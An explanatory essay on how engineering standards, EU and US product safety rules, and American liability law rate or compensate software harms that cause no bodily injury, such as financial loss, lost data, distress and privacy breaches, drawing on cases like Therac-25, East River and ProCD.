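# How risk frameworks rate the severity of software harms that injure no one physically

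## What is a severity rating, and what would it mean to underweight a harm?

A severity rating is a judgement of how bad a harm would be if it happened. It is usually a level on an ordered scale, such as negligible, marginal, critical and catastrophic, with a short description of the harm at each level. Engineers rate severity when deciding which faults to fix first, regulators when deciding which products to take off the market, and AI companies when deciding which dangers call for safeguards. Many of their scales describe the levels mainly in terms of death and injury. Software can do great damage without causing either, for example by draining a bank account, exposing a medical file or putting a false entry in a police record. People disagree about whether the scales give such harm enough weight.

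### Harm, hazard, likelihood and severity

An electric heater whose casing gets too hot can burn someone. The casing is the hazard and the burn is the harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Likelihood is the chance of a burn, which depends on how often people come near the heater, how often the casing overheats and whether they can pull away in time. Severity is how bad the burn is. Risk combines likelihood and severity, so a heater that often causes slight burns may carry about the same risk as one that very rarely kills.

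These terms fit software just as well. A mistake in a payroll program's code is a hazard, and the missing wages are the harm. Frameworks differ more over what counts as harm. ISO/IEC limit it to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, includes economic loss as well as mental and social effects. The EU's AI Act defines risk almost as the ISO/IEC guide does, but the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the Act's 68 defined terms, has no entry for harm.

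### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid that combines likelihood and severity into a single priority. Standards Malaysia's *MS IEC 31010:2021* (2021), the Malaysian edition of an international risk assessment standard, describes the procedure. An organisation puts a scale of consequences (severity) along one side of the grid and a scale of likelihood along the other, most often with three to five points each. To rate a risk, an assessor picks the best-fitting description of the consequence, estimates how likely that consequence is, and reads the priority from the cell where the two meet. Each point on a scale should generally be ten times the one before.

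The standard's sample scale has one column for money and another for health. The top row pairs the maximum credible financial loss with multiple fatalities, and the bottom row pairs the smallest financial loss of interest to the organisation with an injury that needs only first aid. Anyone who fills in such a table equates amounts of money with degrees of injury, intentionally or not, and also decides whose losses to count. Standards Malaysia ties the scales to the objectives of the organisation that draws them up, so a bank might include its own losses but leave out any customer losses it doesn't have to reimburse.

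A severe harm can deserve a low priority if it is rare. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) compared the risks of two infections from blood transfusions in Canada. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and Epstein-Barr virus a severity of 100, then multiplied each figure by the frequency of the virus among blood donors, which was one in a million for HIV and nine in ten for Epstein-Barr. The results were 0.1 for HIV and 90 for Epstein-Barr, so Epstein-Barr was the larger risk by a factor of 900, although HIV was rated a thousand times as severe. A low priority therefore doesn't show that a framework underweights a harm, and a complaint that it does has to concern the severity figure.

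Ratings are also coarse. The cells marked "low" in the Canadian example held risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) had already shown mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and warned that two users can give the same risk opposite ratings. If each level covers a tenfold range, a harm that is twice as bad as another may well get the same rating, so only large gaps between a harm's rating and how bad it really is can be detected.

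### Harm without a machine

Disembodied software affects people through information and decisions, without moving a machine. The legal scholar Ryan Calo drew a similar line in 2015, describing a robot as something that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts. A laptop with a camera can do some sensing and processing, but merely presenting information does not count as acting. In the University of Washington's *Robotics and the law when software can harm you* (2015), Calo said robotics was new because it joined "the promiscuity of data with the capacity to do physical harm".

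Calo treats the distinction as a continuum. He imagines a room that can talk to visitors and order them a takeaway, using a projected human figure, sensors and a line of credit. He also notes that flashing lights can set off epileptic fits. Perlo, Robey and colleagues write in *Embodied AI* (2025) that AI without a body can cause harm "but not directly in the physical world". The word "directly" matters because software can still cause bodily harm through a person, as when a hospital program displays the wrong dose, a nurse gives it and the patient dies.

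Informational harm is harm done through information that leaves the body alone. No standard list of it exists. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, complain that there is no agreed list of harms of any sort, and offer one with more than 66 entries. For software, six broad kinds cover most of the ground:

- Financial loss: a fraudster with a cloned voice talks a pensioner out of her savings.
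- Lost data: a faulty update wipes the only copy of a small firm's customer records.
- Distress: weeks of conversation with a chatbot leave a user convinced that his family is plotting against him.
- Lost privacy: a clinic's badly configured server exposes its patients' test results.
- Lost rights: a benefits agency's program marks a claimant as a fraud, and the payments stop without a hearing.
- Damage to public institutions: fake notices about closed polling stations keep voters at home and lead others to doubt the count.

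One event often causes several of these harms at once. The claimant whom the program marked as a fraud may lose her rent money, her sleep and her good name as well as her right to a hearing. In *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) sorted online harm into physical, emotional, relational and financial types after interviews and card-sorting sessions with 52 people. They concluded that severity also depends on eight other dimensions, including the scale of the harm, its urgency and the vulnerability of the victim.

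### Three ways to underweight a harm

A severity scale can underweight a harm by omitting it, by requiring it to cause a larger loss of welfare than other harms to reach the same level, or by counting each event separately, so that small losses to many people are never added together. In an invented example that shows all three, a heater burns one person, who misses a day's work, and a payroll program fails to pay 10,000 people their month's wages of $4,000 each, or $40 million in total.

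The levels in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for managing hazards in defence systems, provide real thresholds for the comparison. The Department did not write them with payrolls in mind, so the example tests the form of the scale and is no criticism of its use for weapons and vehicles. Leaving out the environmental criteria, the levels are these:

| Level | Injury or illness | Monetary loss |
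|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | One or more lost work days | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Under $100,000 |

The burn is marginal. The payroll failure could be off the scale, negligible or catastrophic, depending on how the assessor reads the rules.

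If an assessor reads the Department of Defense's definitions strictly, its severity scale covers a burn but not wages that never arrive. The department defines a mishap as an event that results in death, injury, occupational illness, environmental damage, or damage to or loss of equipment or property. It defines monetary loss as the sum of the costs of repair and replacement, clean-up, injury and illness, environmental liabilities and fines. Unpaid wages have no obvious place in either definition, though a lawyer might argue that they are property.

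Suppose the assessor decides to count wages after all. A financial loss reaches the marginal level at $100,000, which is 25 months' pay for one of these workers, while an injury reaches it by causing a single day off work. To judge whether the financial threshold is too high, we need to express the harm of the burn in dollars. If the burn is about as bad for its victim as losing $2,000, then fifty people who each lose $2,000 suffer as much in total as fifty people with burns. Yet their combined loss only just reaches the level that one burn reaches alone. On that assumption, the scale sets the threshold for financial loss fifty times too high.

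Whether the losses are added together depends on what the assessor treats as the event. The payroll error is catastrophic, level with a death, if it is assessed as one failure that cost $40 million, but negligible if it is assessed as 10,000 separate underpayments of $4,000. The matrix does not correct for the repetition, because a negligible mishap that happens as often as the scale allows still gets only a medium priority, the same as a catastrophic mishap that the assessor thinks improbable. Standards Malaysia lists among the method's limits that nobody can define how many low risks make a medium one, and warns in the same standard that a frequent risk with a low impact can have large cumulative consequences.

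A matrix that rates harms one at a time will miss the combined weight of 10,000 burns as well as that of many small informational harms. Failing to add up harms is therefore not in itself a bias against informational harm. It becomes one if the scale adds up injuries but not losses, or if software tends to do a small amount of harm to many people. The second condition is plausible because, for example, a payroll program with a faulty line runs that line for every worker.

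### What a low rating proves

A low rating doesn't show that a scale underweights a harm unless there is a separate benchmark for how bad the harm is. The comparison above depended on valuing the burn at $2,000. If the burn had hurt for months and left a scar, and its victim would have paid $200,000 to avoid it, the threshold for financial loss would be half the threshold for injury, and the scale would overweight financial loss. Governments and health researchers have such benchmarks, including the value of a statistical life (the sum governments use to value preventing one expected death) and the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY (one year of healthy life lost), but each depends on choices that people dispute.

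The facts of the case can change the answer as much as the exchange rate between kinds of harm does. If the employer pays the missing wages two days later, most workers suffer little more than an anxious weekend and perhaps a late fee. If the money never comes, some of them lose their homes. Khan and Prithula treat reversibility and duration as parts of severity. They also scored how directly each category of harm counts as wrong under eleven ethical theories. Physical harm scored 2.91 out of 3, psychological harm 2.45 and financial harm 1.91. The scores give some support to rating bodily harm higher as a class. But they reflect the researchers' own reading of the theories, and they compare kinds of harm rather than individual cases, so they cannot settle whether a blister is worse than an eviction.

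Several findings would count against the claim that a framework underweights informational harm. The simplest is that the framework has separate entries for such harms. Microsoft's template for assessing the harms of a technology has rows for distress, economic loss, manipulation and the loss of dignity, liberty and privacy, next to one for physical damage, and it has columns for both severity and scale. In the completed example, the potential for distress, privacy loss and manipulation is high and the potential for physical damage is low. A broad definition of harm is weaker evidence, because the severity scale may still omit some of the harms that the definition covers. OPSS, for example, counts economic loss as harm, but the severity categories it cites, from EU guidelines on dangerous products, range from effects treatable with first aid to death, and none describes a loss of money.

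If a framework has rows for non-physical harms, the claim that it underweights them is wrong if its thresholds match the benchmark, so that a financial loss or a breach of privacy reaches each level at about the same point as an equally bad injury. The match should be judged loosely, because the levels are tenfold steps apart and assessors disagree. The claim that a framework never adds up losses is wrong if it rates the total loss from one cause, as the Department of Defense does for the costs it recognises.

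A framework may also omit a harm because others are responsible for it. In the foreword to its safety standard, the Department of Defense states that it does not intend to make safety staff responsible for managing hazards in other disciplines. Similarly, a heater standard does not need to rate privacy losses if a data protection authority handles them under its own rules. The omission matters when no other framework covers the harm, or when the one that does sets its threshold too high.

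## How do engineering standards and product safety law rate harm that is not bodily?

Most engineering scales have no level for informational harm. They rank deaths and injuries, and some also rank damage to property or the environment. Product safety law developed to address the same kinds of harm. The EU has since extended its rules to cover mental health and, in the European Commission's view, software. The American product safety regulator leaves privacy breaches to other agencies unless they could also injure someone.

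### The American military standard

MIL-STD-882E is the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard. Its current text, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (US Department of Defense, 2023), dates from 27 September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E*, presented the change alongside the Pentagon's plan for reducing harm to civilians. According to a briefing at NDIA, a defence industry association, by 2024 a review had found 62 gaps in the standard and a successor was under discussion. The US Air Force (2026) still cited MIL-STD-882E in safety rules of May 2026.

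The severity table in the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* covers some financial losses but not distress, lost privacy or lost rights. The standard raised the dollar thresholds of the previous edition, which placed any loss of more than $1 million in the top level. It also added a method for assessing software.

Under that method, an assessor puts each software function into one of five categories according to how much control it has over hazardous hardware. The top category covers functions that act on their own, with no time for anyone to step in. A lower category covers functions that only give an operator safety-related information. The bottom category, "no safety impact", covers functions that neither control such hardware nor supply such information. The assessor then combines the category with the severity of the possible mishap to get an index from 1 to 5. An index of 1 requires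 analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing, while an index of 5 requires no safety-specific work.

Everything in the bottom category gets a 5, whatever the severity. On a strict reading, that category includes a payroll program that could cost workers $40 million.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, shows most clearly why engineers care so much about control over hardware. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993.

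The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the entry within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but the software kept part of the X-ray setup, and the strong beam hit the patient with no target in the way. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 rads prescribed.

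An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same programming error. The error blew fuses but hurt nobody, because independent circuits shut the beam off. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis did not consider programming errors.

The same coding mistake was a nuisance in one radiation machine and lethal in another. An engineer would sensibly conclude that a software fault is as severe as the worst harm the attached hardware can do. That rule works well for radiation machines, but it gives no severity rating for a program that controls no hardware and harms people through what it records about them.

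### Industrial plants, cars and medical devices

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Its sample severity scale has four levels: minor injury; serious permanent injury or one death; several deaths; and very many deaths. An assessor combines the level with other factors, such as how often people are in the danger zone and whether they could escape, to decide how reliable the safety system must be. None of these levels covers informational harm. IEC 61508 acknowledges in a note that the scale deals with injury and death, and that anyone concerned with environmental or material damage would need to develop another. Companies may also use the standard to protect equipment when a failure would be expensive, but it provides no financial thresholds.

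ISO 26262 adapts the approach to cars. It has four severity classes:

- S0: no injuries.
- S1: light and moderate injuries.
- S2: severe and life-threatening injuries, with survival probable.
- S3: life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, and fatal injuries.

Assessors may use S0 when a fault can cause only material damage, and an S0 hazard needs no safety integrity level, the grade that determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the part. The scale separates bodily injury from all other harm, and it does not rate informational harm below property damage. A fault that publishes the driver's movements for the past year gets the same rating as one that wrecks an empty parked car.

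IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, is more relevant to disembodied software because it covers programs that are medical devices in their own right, such as one that checks scans for tumours. Manufacturers put software in class C if a failure could contribute to death or serious injury, in class B if the worst outcome is a non-serious injury, and in class A if a failure could not injure anyone. Since a 2015 amendment, class A has also included software whose risks are acceptable because of safeguards outside it. Manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, so a low chance of failure does not lower the class. The standard requires a detailed design for every unit of code in class C software, but not in class A software.

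The scan reader could easily belong in class C, because a missed tumour can kill. The risk of the same program exposing every patient's scans on the internet would not by itself justify a class above A. The standard thus covers harm that software causes through information only if it leads to bodily harm.

| Standard | Lowest level | Highest level | Informational harm on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
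| MIL-STD-882E | No lost work day, or a loss under $100,000 | Death, permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more | Some financial losses |
| IEC 61508 (sample scale) | Minor injury | Very many deaths | None |
| ISO 26262 | No injuries | Life-threatening injury with survival uncertain, or death | None |
| IEC 62304 | No injury, or a risk that outside safeguards make acceptable | Death or serious injury | None |

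### What the standards mean by harm

Many of these scales are based on the definition of harm in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for drafters of safety standards. The 1999 edition defined harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of people", and also counted property damage and environmental damage. The 2014 edition dropped the word "physical" and left the rest unchanged. Its foreword lists eight main changes, and this is not among them unless it comes under "updating of terms used in the context of consumer safety".

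The deletion of "physical" is weak evidence that ISO/IEC wanted to extend the definition to psychological injury. In the old wording, "physical" most naturally describes the injury and not the damage to health, so mental illness arguably counted already. In their guide on child safety, published in the same year, ISO/IEC (2014) covered only bodily harm and expressly excluded economic consequences and psychological harm, such as that caused by intimidation. If the organisations had meant to bring distress into safety standards generally, a guide about children would have been a likely place to start.

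The new wording has spread slowly, partly because ISO/IEC intended it only for new standards and for existing ones as they came up for revision. It appears in a 2016 standard for offshore oil and gas installations, according to IADC's *Harm*, an entry in the drilling industry's lexicon. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, used "physical injury" in its 2007 edition and "injury" in its 2019 edition. "Physical injury" remains in European Commission guidance on toy safety and in *harm* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary. Another Electropedia entry is narrower still, covering physical injury or damage to "persons, property, and livestock".

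The change of wording makes little difference in practice, as ISO 14971 shows. The 2019 edition applies to risks from data and systems security as well as from electricity and radiation. It has no fixed severity scale, so each manufacturer sets its own. The sample scale in the companion guidance runs from inconvenience or temporary discomfort to death. A manufacturer could add a row for exposed records, but the definition of harm gives it no obvious reason to, because neither edition of the guide mentions privacy, rights or money. The definition leaves open whether lost data counts as damaged property. ISO/IEC confirmed the guide's 2014 text without changes in July 2025.

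### The EU's severity levels

National authorities in the EU use the Safety Gate alert system to warn one another about dangerous products. To decide how urgent a warning is, they need a common way to rate severity. The European Commission's *Risk Assessment Guidelines for Consumer Products* (2019) gave them four severity levels and a table that graded 24 types of injury, including cuts, bruises and infections.

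The Commission demonstrated the method on a hammer with a weak head, which has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking during the hammer's life. If it does, there is a 1 in 10 chance that a piece hits the user, then a 1 in 3 chance that it hits the user's head rather than elsewhere on the upper body, and then a 1 in 20 chance that it strikes an eye. Multiplying these gives 1 in 6,000. Losing the sight of one eye is a level 3 injury, which at that probability makes the hammer a "high" risk, one step below "serious".

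Psychological harm had no row in the injury table. The closest entries were physical effects on the brain and nerves, such as epileptic seizures and the illness painters can get from years of exposure to solvents. Assessors could still have graded depression under the general descriptions of the four levels, since the Commission called the table a guide and not a complete list. But it warned that departing from the table would make ratings less uniform, and asked assessors to explain any departure.

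The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) replaced the guidelines on 13 December 2024. It contains no list of injuries. Its severity table has one column for harm to health and safety and a new one for other harm. In shortened form it looks like this:

| Level | Harm to health or safety | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Death, or more than about 10% disability | Large and irreversible in several respects |
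| 3 | Usually needs a hospital stay and affects functioning for over six months, or causes permanent loss of function | Significant, and reversible only with great effort by specialists |
| 2 | May need a hospital visit; recovery within six months | Reversible in time, with specialist help |
| 1 | First aid is enough | Usually soon reversible without specialist help |

This table is evidence that not all product safety scales omit non-bodily harm. It places large, irreversible non-bodily harm at the same level as a death, which is a low threshold compared with $10 million. But the Commission gives no examples of what "large" means, and authorities can choose whether to use the column.

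Authorities may also use this column only for interests that the EU's product-specific laws protect. The Commission's examples include property, public security and economic transactions. Since August 2025, EU rules on radio equipment have required many internet-connected devices to protect personal data, so an authority could plausibly use the column for a talking doll that leaks recordings of a child. For a stand-alone app that no such law covers, authorities can use only the health and safety column. That gap should narrow in December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, are due to apply to software as well as devices.

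The health column fits mental illness badly. If a chatbot leaves a user too depressed to work for a year and a family doctor treats him at home, his illness lasts too long for level 2. It doesn't meet level 3 either, because it requires no hospital stay and causes no permanent loss of function. A slow-healing back injury can also fit neither level, but this probably happens more often with mental illness because doctors treat so much of it outside hospitals. The Commission has softened one of its tests by requiring authorities to consider the effect on a victim's "quality of life" rather than "functioning", the term in the 2019 guidelines, but it has hardly changed the descriptions of the levels.

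Neither version adds up harm across users. The probability in the grid is the chance that a scenario happens during the life of one product, however many the manufacturer sells. If a chatbot causes a four-month depression in one user in 2,000, the harm is level 2 and the risk is "medium". The rating is the same if the chatbot has ten million users and 5,000 of them become depressed. Physical products such as hammers are rated the same way, but few hammer makers gain customers as quickly as a popular app does. The 2019 guidelines considered the number of users later, when authorities chose how to respond to a risk. The Commission advised them that even a less-than-serious risk might call for quick action if many people used the product. The 2024 criteria have no equivalent passage.

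### Mental health and software in EU law

The European Parliament and Council's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), requires businesses to sell only safe products and has applied since December 2024. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) include mental health in safety, so a product's design and foreseeable use should not harm people's cognitive abilities or "cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep quality". Apps, chatbots and other software count as products. The Regulation also covers the safety risks of low-risk AI products where no more specific EU law does.

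Lawyers have questioned how much of this is in the Regulation itself. Matheson, an Irish law firm, finds only a "passing reference" to mental health in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, considers the inclusion of pure software questionable given how the Regulation came about. The Commission reads "any item" in the Regulation's definition of a product as covering intangible things, whereas the EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly names software. The Commission notes that the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

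If the Commission's reading holds, a company whose chatbot makes users ill will have duties much like those of a company whose heater burns them. It must assess the risk in advance, correct the product, and report accidents that cause death or serious adverse effects on someone's health and safety, including illnesses and chronic health effects. Clinical depression could qualify, but the loss of someone's savings could not unless it made them ill.

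The guidelines still show signs of a regime designed for physical objects. The Commission's example of how software might endanger consumers in combination with another product is an update that overworks a device's processor until the device overheats.

### The American regulator's remit

In 2018, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) held a hearing on household products connected to the internet. In its notice, the CPSC listed the hazards these products might create: fire, burns, shocks, trips and falls, cuts, bruises and exposure to chemicals. It said it would not address personal data security and privacy as hazards.

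A later staff paper, the CPSC's *Status Report to the Commission on the Internet of Things*, added that privacy is outside the agency's work only "absent an associated unreasonable risk of injury". The agency has no role if a hacker copies the cooking times from a smart oven to work out when its owner is away, but it does if the hacker uses the same weakness to switch the oven on at night. The condition follows from the agency's founding statute, which defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness.

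Some people had urged the agency to go further. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2018) concluded from the notice that the agency would not do so for the time being, though it thought the agency might extend its reach later. In its testimony, the Consumer Federation of America (2018) instead quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that attacks on data were turning into attacks on "flesh, steel and concrete", and argued that these could cause deaths, injuries and property damage. This was probably the best argument to make to an agency with that statute. The federation also accepted the agency's premise, since it treated attacks on data as important because of the physical harm they cause.

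The staff report describes a division of labour in which different federal agencies handle cybersecurity, privacy and product safety, so the agency's refusal doesn't by itself show that the United States underweights privacy. The National Law Review noted at the time that the Federal Trade Commission was already overseeing the privacy of connected products. The drawback of this arrangement is that nobody has to compare physical harm with privacy harm, for example by deciding how severe a burn is relative to a stolen identity.

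### Scales built for machines

Engineers reply to the charge of underweighting that they built these scales for machines and never meant to rank every harm. A row for humiliation would not help someone decide how reliable a chemical plant's shutdown system must be. IEC 61508 acknowledges this limit in its note about developing other scales, and ISO/IEC likewise warned that particular fields might need publications of their own to supplement their guide. The car industry has one in ISO/SAE 21434, its cybersecurity standard, which rates safety, financial, operational and privacy damage separately. It can therefore rate the leak of a driver's movements, which ISO 26262 does not cover.

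The injury levels also rest on a principle that does not depend on machines. The European Commission argued in 2019 that authorities can justifiably put more effort into avoiding irreversible consequences than into preventing temporary discomfort. That is a good reason to rank a lost hand above a weekend of anxiety, but it would equally be a reason to rank the publication of someone's psychiatric records, which nobody can undo, above a broken finger that heals in six weeks.

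The reply is convincing for IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, whose users assess physical equipment and can turn to other standards for the rest. It is less convincing when people use a scale outside its original purpose. The Australian government publishes the European Commission's *Severity of injury* table among its material on vehicle recalls. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how to use the car standard in military projects, because the military standard gives little detail on how to reduce risks of different sizes. Both uses are reasonable because they apply guidance for one kind of machine to another. But a company that used ISO 26262's severity classes to decide how carefully to build its customer database would rate every fault S0.

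The age of the rules cannot explain why they omit harms other than damage to health when they deliberately cover software that runs no machine. IEC 62304 covers such software, and the Commission has placed apps and chatbots under the General Product Safety Regulation. On the Commission's reading, the maker of a meditation app has to consider whether the app could cause depression, but a leak of users' private notes counts only if it damages somebody's health.

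## Why did liability law seldom compensate financial and data losses caused by software?

People who lost money or data because of faulty software usually faced at least one of three barriers to compensation under liability law. Courts rarely allow claims for purely financial loss in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract. Lawyers doubted that software was a product, which mattered because the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless. Software companies' licence terms also removed most of the rights their customers would have had under contract law. A new EU directive lowers some of these barriers but leaves the rule on financial loss in place.

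### Pure economic loss

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from an injury to a person or damage to property. If a defective heater burns its owner and she misses a day's work, she can normally claim the day's pay from the manufacturer, because the burn caused the loss. A worker who misses a month's pay because of a fault in a payroll program usually has no tort claim against the program's maker, because the loss did not result from an injury or property damage.

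A leading American statement of the rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *East River Steamship Corp. et al. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc* (1986). Delaval had supplied turbines for four oil supertankers at $1.4 million per turbine. In December 1977, a few months after one of the ships first sailed, its turbine began to leak steam and later failed in a storm in the Gulf of Alaska. One of the turbine's rings had almost disintegrated. Inspectors found similar damage on two sister ships, and on the fourth somebody had installed a valve backwards. The faults injured nobody and damaged only the turbines. The companies that had chartered the ships sued for more than $8 million in repair costs and lost income.

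The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in tort to stop a product from damaging itself. They based this partly on severity. Quoting an earlier opinion, they said an injury can be an "overwhelming misfortune" for which the victim is unprepared, whereas a business with a broken turbine loses income or the value of the turbine and can insure against both. They also thought contract law suited such losses better, since buyer and seller can agree in advance who will pay for a breakdown, and a buyer who takes on more of the risk pays a lower price. The charterers had accepted the ships "as is" and taken responsibility for repairs.

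The justices also worried that tort claims might never end. If the charterers could recover, the companies that subchartered the ships might claim for the delays, then the charterers' customers might claim too, and the manufacturer could owe "vast sums". The Court cited *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, had expressed the same fear. An accounting firm had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and a lender had relied on it. Cardozo refused to let the lender sue for negligence, because one careless slip could then expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The accountants had supplied 32 copies of the balance sheet, whereas a popular program runs on millions of computers, and its users' customers may also lose money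 when it fails.

This defence of the rule does not depend on money mattering less than health. A firm that buys accounting software can keep back-ups and buy insurance, and it knows far better than the software company what a day without its accounts would cost. If the software company had to pay for every downstream loss, it might raise its prices sharply or stop selling useful programs.

Some American courts had taken the opposite view, and the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that they raised "legitimate questions". Those courts thought it arbitrary that a claimant could recover a financial loss that came with an injury but not the same loss on its own. They also argued that manufacturers could predict product failures and insure against them. A few courts took a middle position and allowed claims by users whom a defect had endangered, but not by users who were only disappointed with the product.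 The Supreme Court found that distinction too vague for manufacturers to plan around.

The Court's reasoning is much more persuasive for shipping companies than for households because it relies on commercial parties generally having similar bargaining power. A pensioner who downloads a budgeting app cannot negotiate its terms and is unlikely to have insurance that covers the app sending her rent to the wrong account. Cardozo's fear is also a weaker reason to deny claims from the app's own customers, whom its maker can count, than claims from everyone else who might lose money as a result of those customers' losses.

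It was unclear whether lost data counted as property damage or economic loss. If a faulty program wipes a disk, the disk still works, and the owner has lost only what was on it. American courts disagreed about this question when interpreting insurance policies. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that a power cut that erased programming information from a company's computers had caused "physical damage". Three years later, in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury*, a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. AOL's insurer therefore did not have to defend it against customers who complained that a new version of its program had disrupted their computers. Neither case was about product liability, but a claimant who had to prove property damage would have faced the same difficulty.

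### Is software a product?

In a negligence case, the claimant has to prove that the defendant was careless, whereas under strict product liability it is enough to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm. Strict liability is considerably easier to prove for someone who has never seen a program's code or its maker's testing records, but it applies only if the program counts as a product.

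Two decisions of the same federal appeals court, neither of them about software, shaped the American debate. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from a 1964 crash that killed everyone on an airliner approaching Las Vegas. The pilots had a Jeppesen chart that showed the approach from above and from the side. The two drawings appeared to share a scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other three. Although the words and figures on the chart were correct, the court upheld the finding that it was a defective product, because the chart's purpose was to let a pilot take in the information at a glance.

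In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The court ruled against them because product liability law covers tangible things, not the ideas in a book. The judges feared that publishers would publish fewer ideas if they were liable without fault for every wrong one. They likened an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might count as a product, like the compass.

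That remark was an aside, and it left plenty of room for doubt. A tax program that adds incorrectly is much like a misleading chart, but a program that answers questions in prose is harder to classify. This is one reason the issue has returned in American lawsuits over chatbots and social media. Software written for a single client raises a different doubt, because the programmer is arguably providing a service, as an architect does, and service providers are generally liable only if they were careless.

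The doubt about whether software was a product applied to bodily harm as well as other harm. The mushroom hunters' injuries were about as severe as a person can survive, and they lost their case because the harm came from information in an encyclopedia. The free-speech argument behind that result is strong for encyclopedias but weak for a payroll program, because nobody buys one for its ideas.

In American contract law, courts mostly treated packaged software as "goods" under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other commercial dealings that nearly every state has adopted. Buyers therefore received the Code's implied warranties, such as the promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but sellers could disclaim these warranties if they followed the Code's rules.

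### Licence terms

The Supreme Court had left the charterers with only the remedies in their contracts. Software licences typically disclaimed all warranties, excluded consequential losses (such as the profits a customer loses when a program fails) and limited any compensation to the price of the software. Customers often saw these terms only after paying, on or inside the box, so courts had to decide whether the terms were part of the contract.

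*Step-Saver v. Wyse* (1991), an early decision by a federal appeals court, favoured the customer. Step-Saver Data Systems sold computer systems to law and medical offices. In 1986 and 1987 it bought 142 copies of a program that was supposed to let several terminals share one computer. It ordered them by telephone, and each arrived in a box printed with a notice that disclaimed nearly all warranties. The systems worked badly, some of Step-Saver's customers sued it, and Step-Saver sued the makers of the program and of the terminals. The court held that buyer and seller already had a contract without the notice, and that the notice was a proposal to change that contract in an important way, which Step-Saver had not agreed to.

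In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), however, Judge Frank Easterbrook held that a licence inside a software box bound the buyer, because the box mentioned the licence, the software displayed it and the buyer could have returned the package for a refund. Matthew Zeidenberg had bought ProCD's database of telephone listings and offered the listings for sale online, which the licence prohibited. The case was about copying rather than faulty software, but Easterbrook also discussed warranties. He wrote that if terms inside the box did not count, sellers would have to pay for all the consequences of any shortfall in performance, which would "drive prices through the ceiling".

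The construction company M.A. Mortenson used a program made by Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. The program malfunctioned, and by Mortenson's account its winning bid was $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had supplied a corrected version to some other customers. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), the Washington Supreme Court nonetheless followed the reasoning in *ProCD* and enforced the software's licence, which limited Mortenson's compensation to what it had paid for the program.

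Timberline's position has some merit. A company that sells a program for a modest price cannot tell whether a customer will use it to bid for a garage or a hospital, and if it had to cover losses on the hospital bid, it would have to charge the garage builder more. Mortenson knew the size of its bid and could have checked it by hand. But customers seldom read terms that limit liability and can rarely change them, and competing sellers tend to offer similar terms. Only Timberline could have repaired the bug. A seller whose liability stops at a refund has little financial reason, apart from its reputation, to warn every customer about a fault it has found.

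The Uniform Commercial Code explicitly treats bodily harm differently from commercial loss. If a seller of consumer goods excludes compensation for the consequences of a personal injury, courts presume that the term is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. They make no such presumption if the loss is commercial. A licence could therefore defeat Mortenson's claim for $1.95 million more easily than a consumer's claim for a burnt hand. This is good evidence that the law ranks bodily harm above commercial loss, though the victims also differ, and a construction company can protect itself better than most consumers can.

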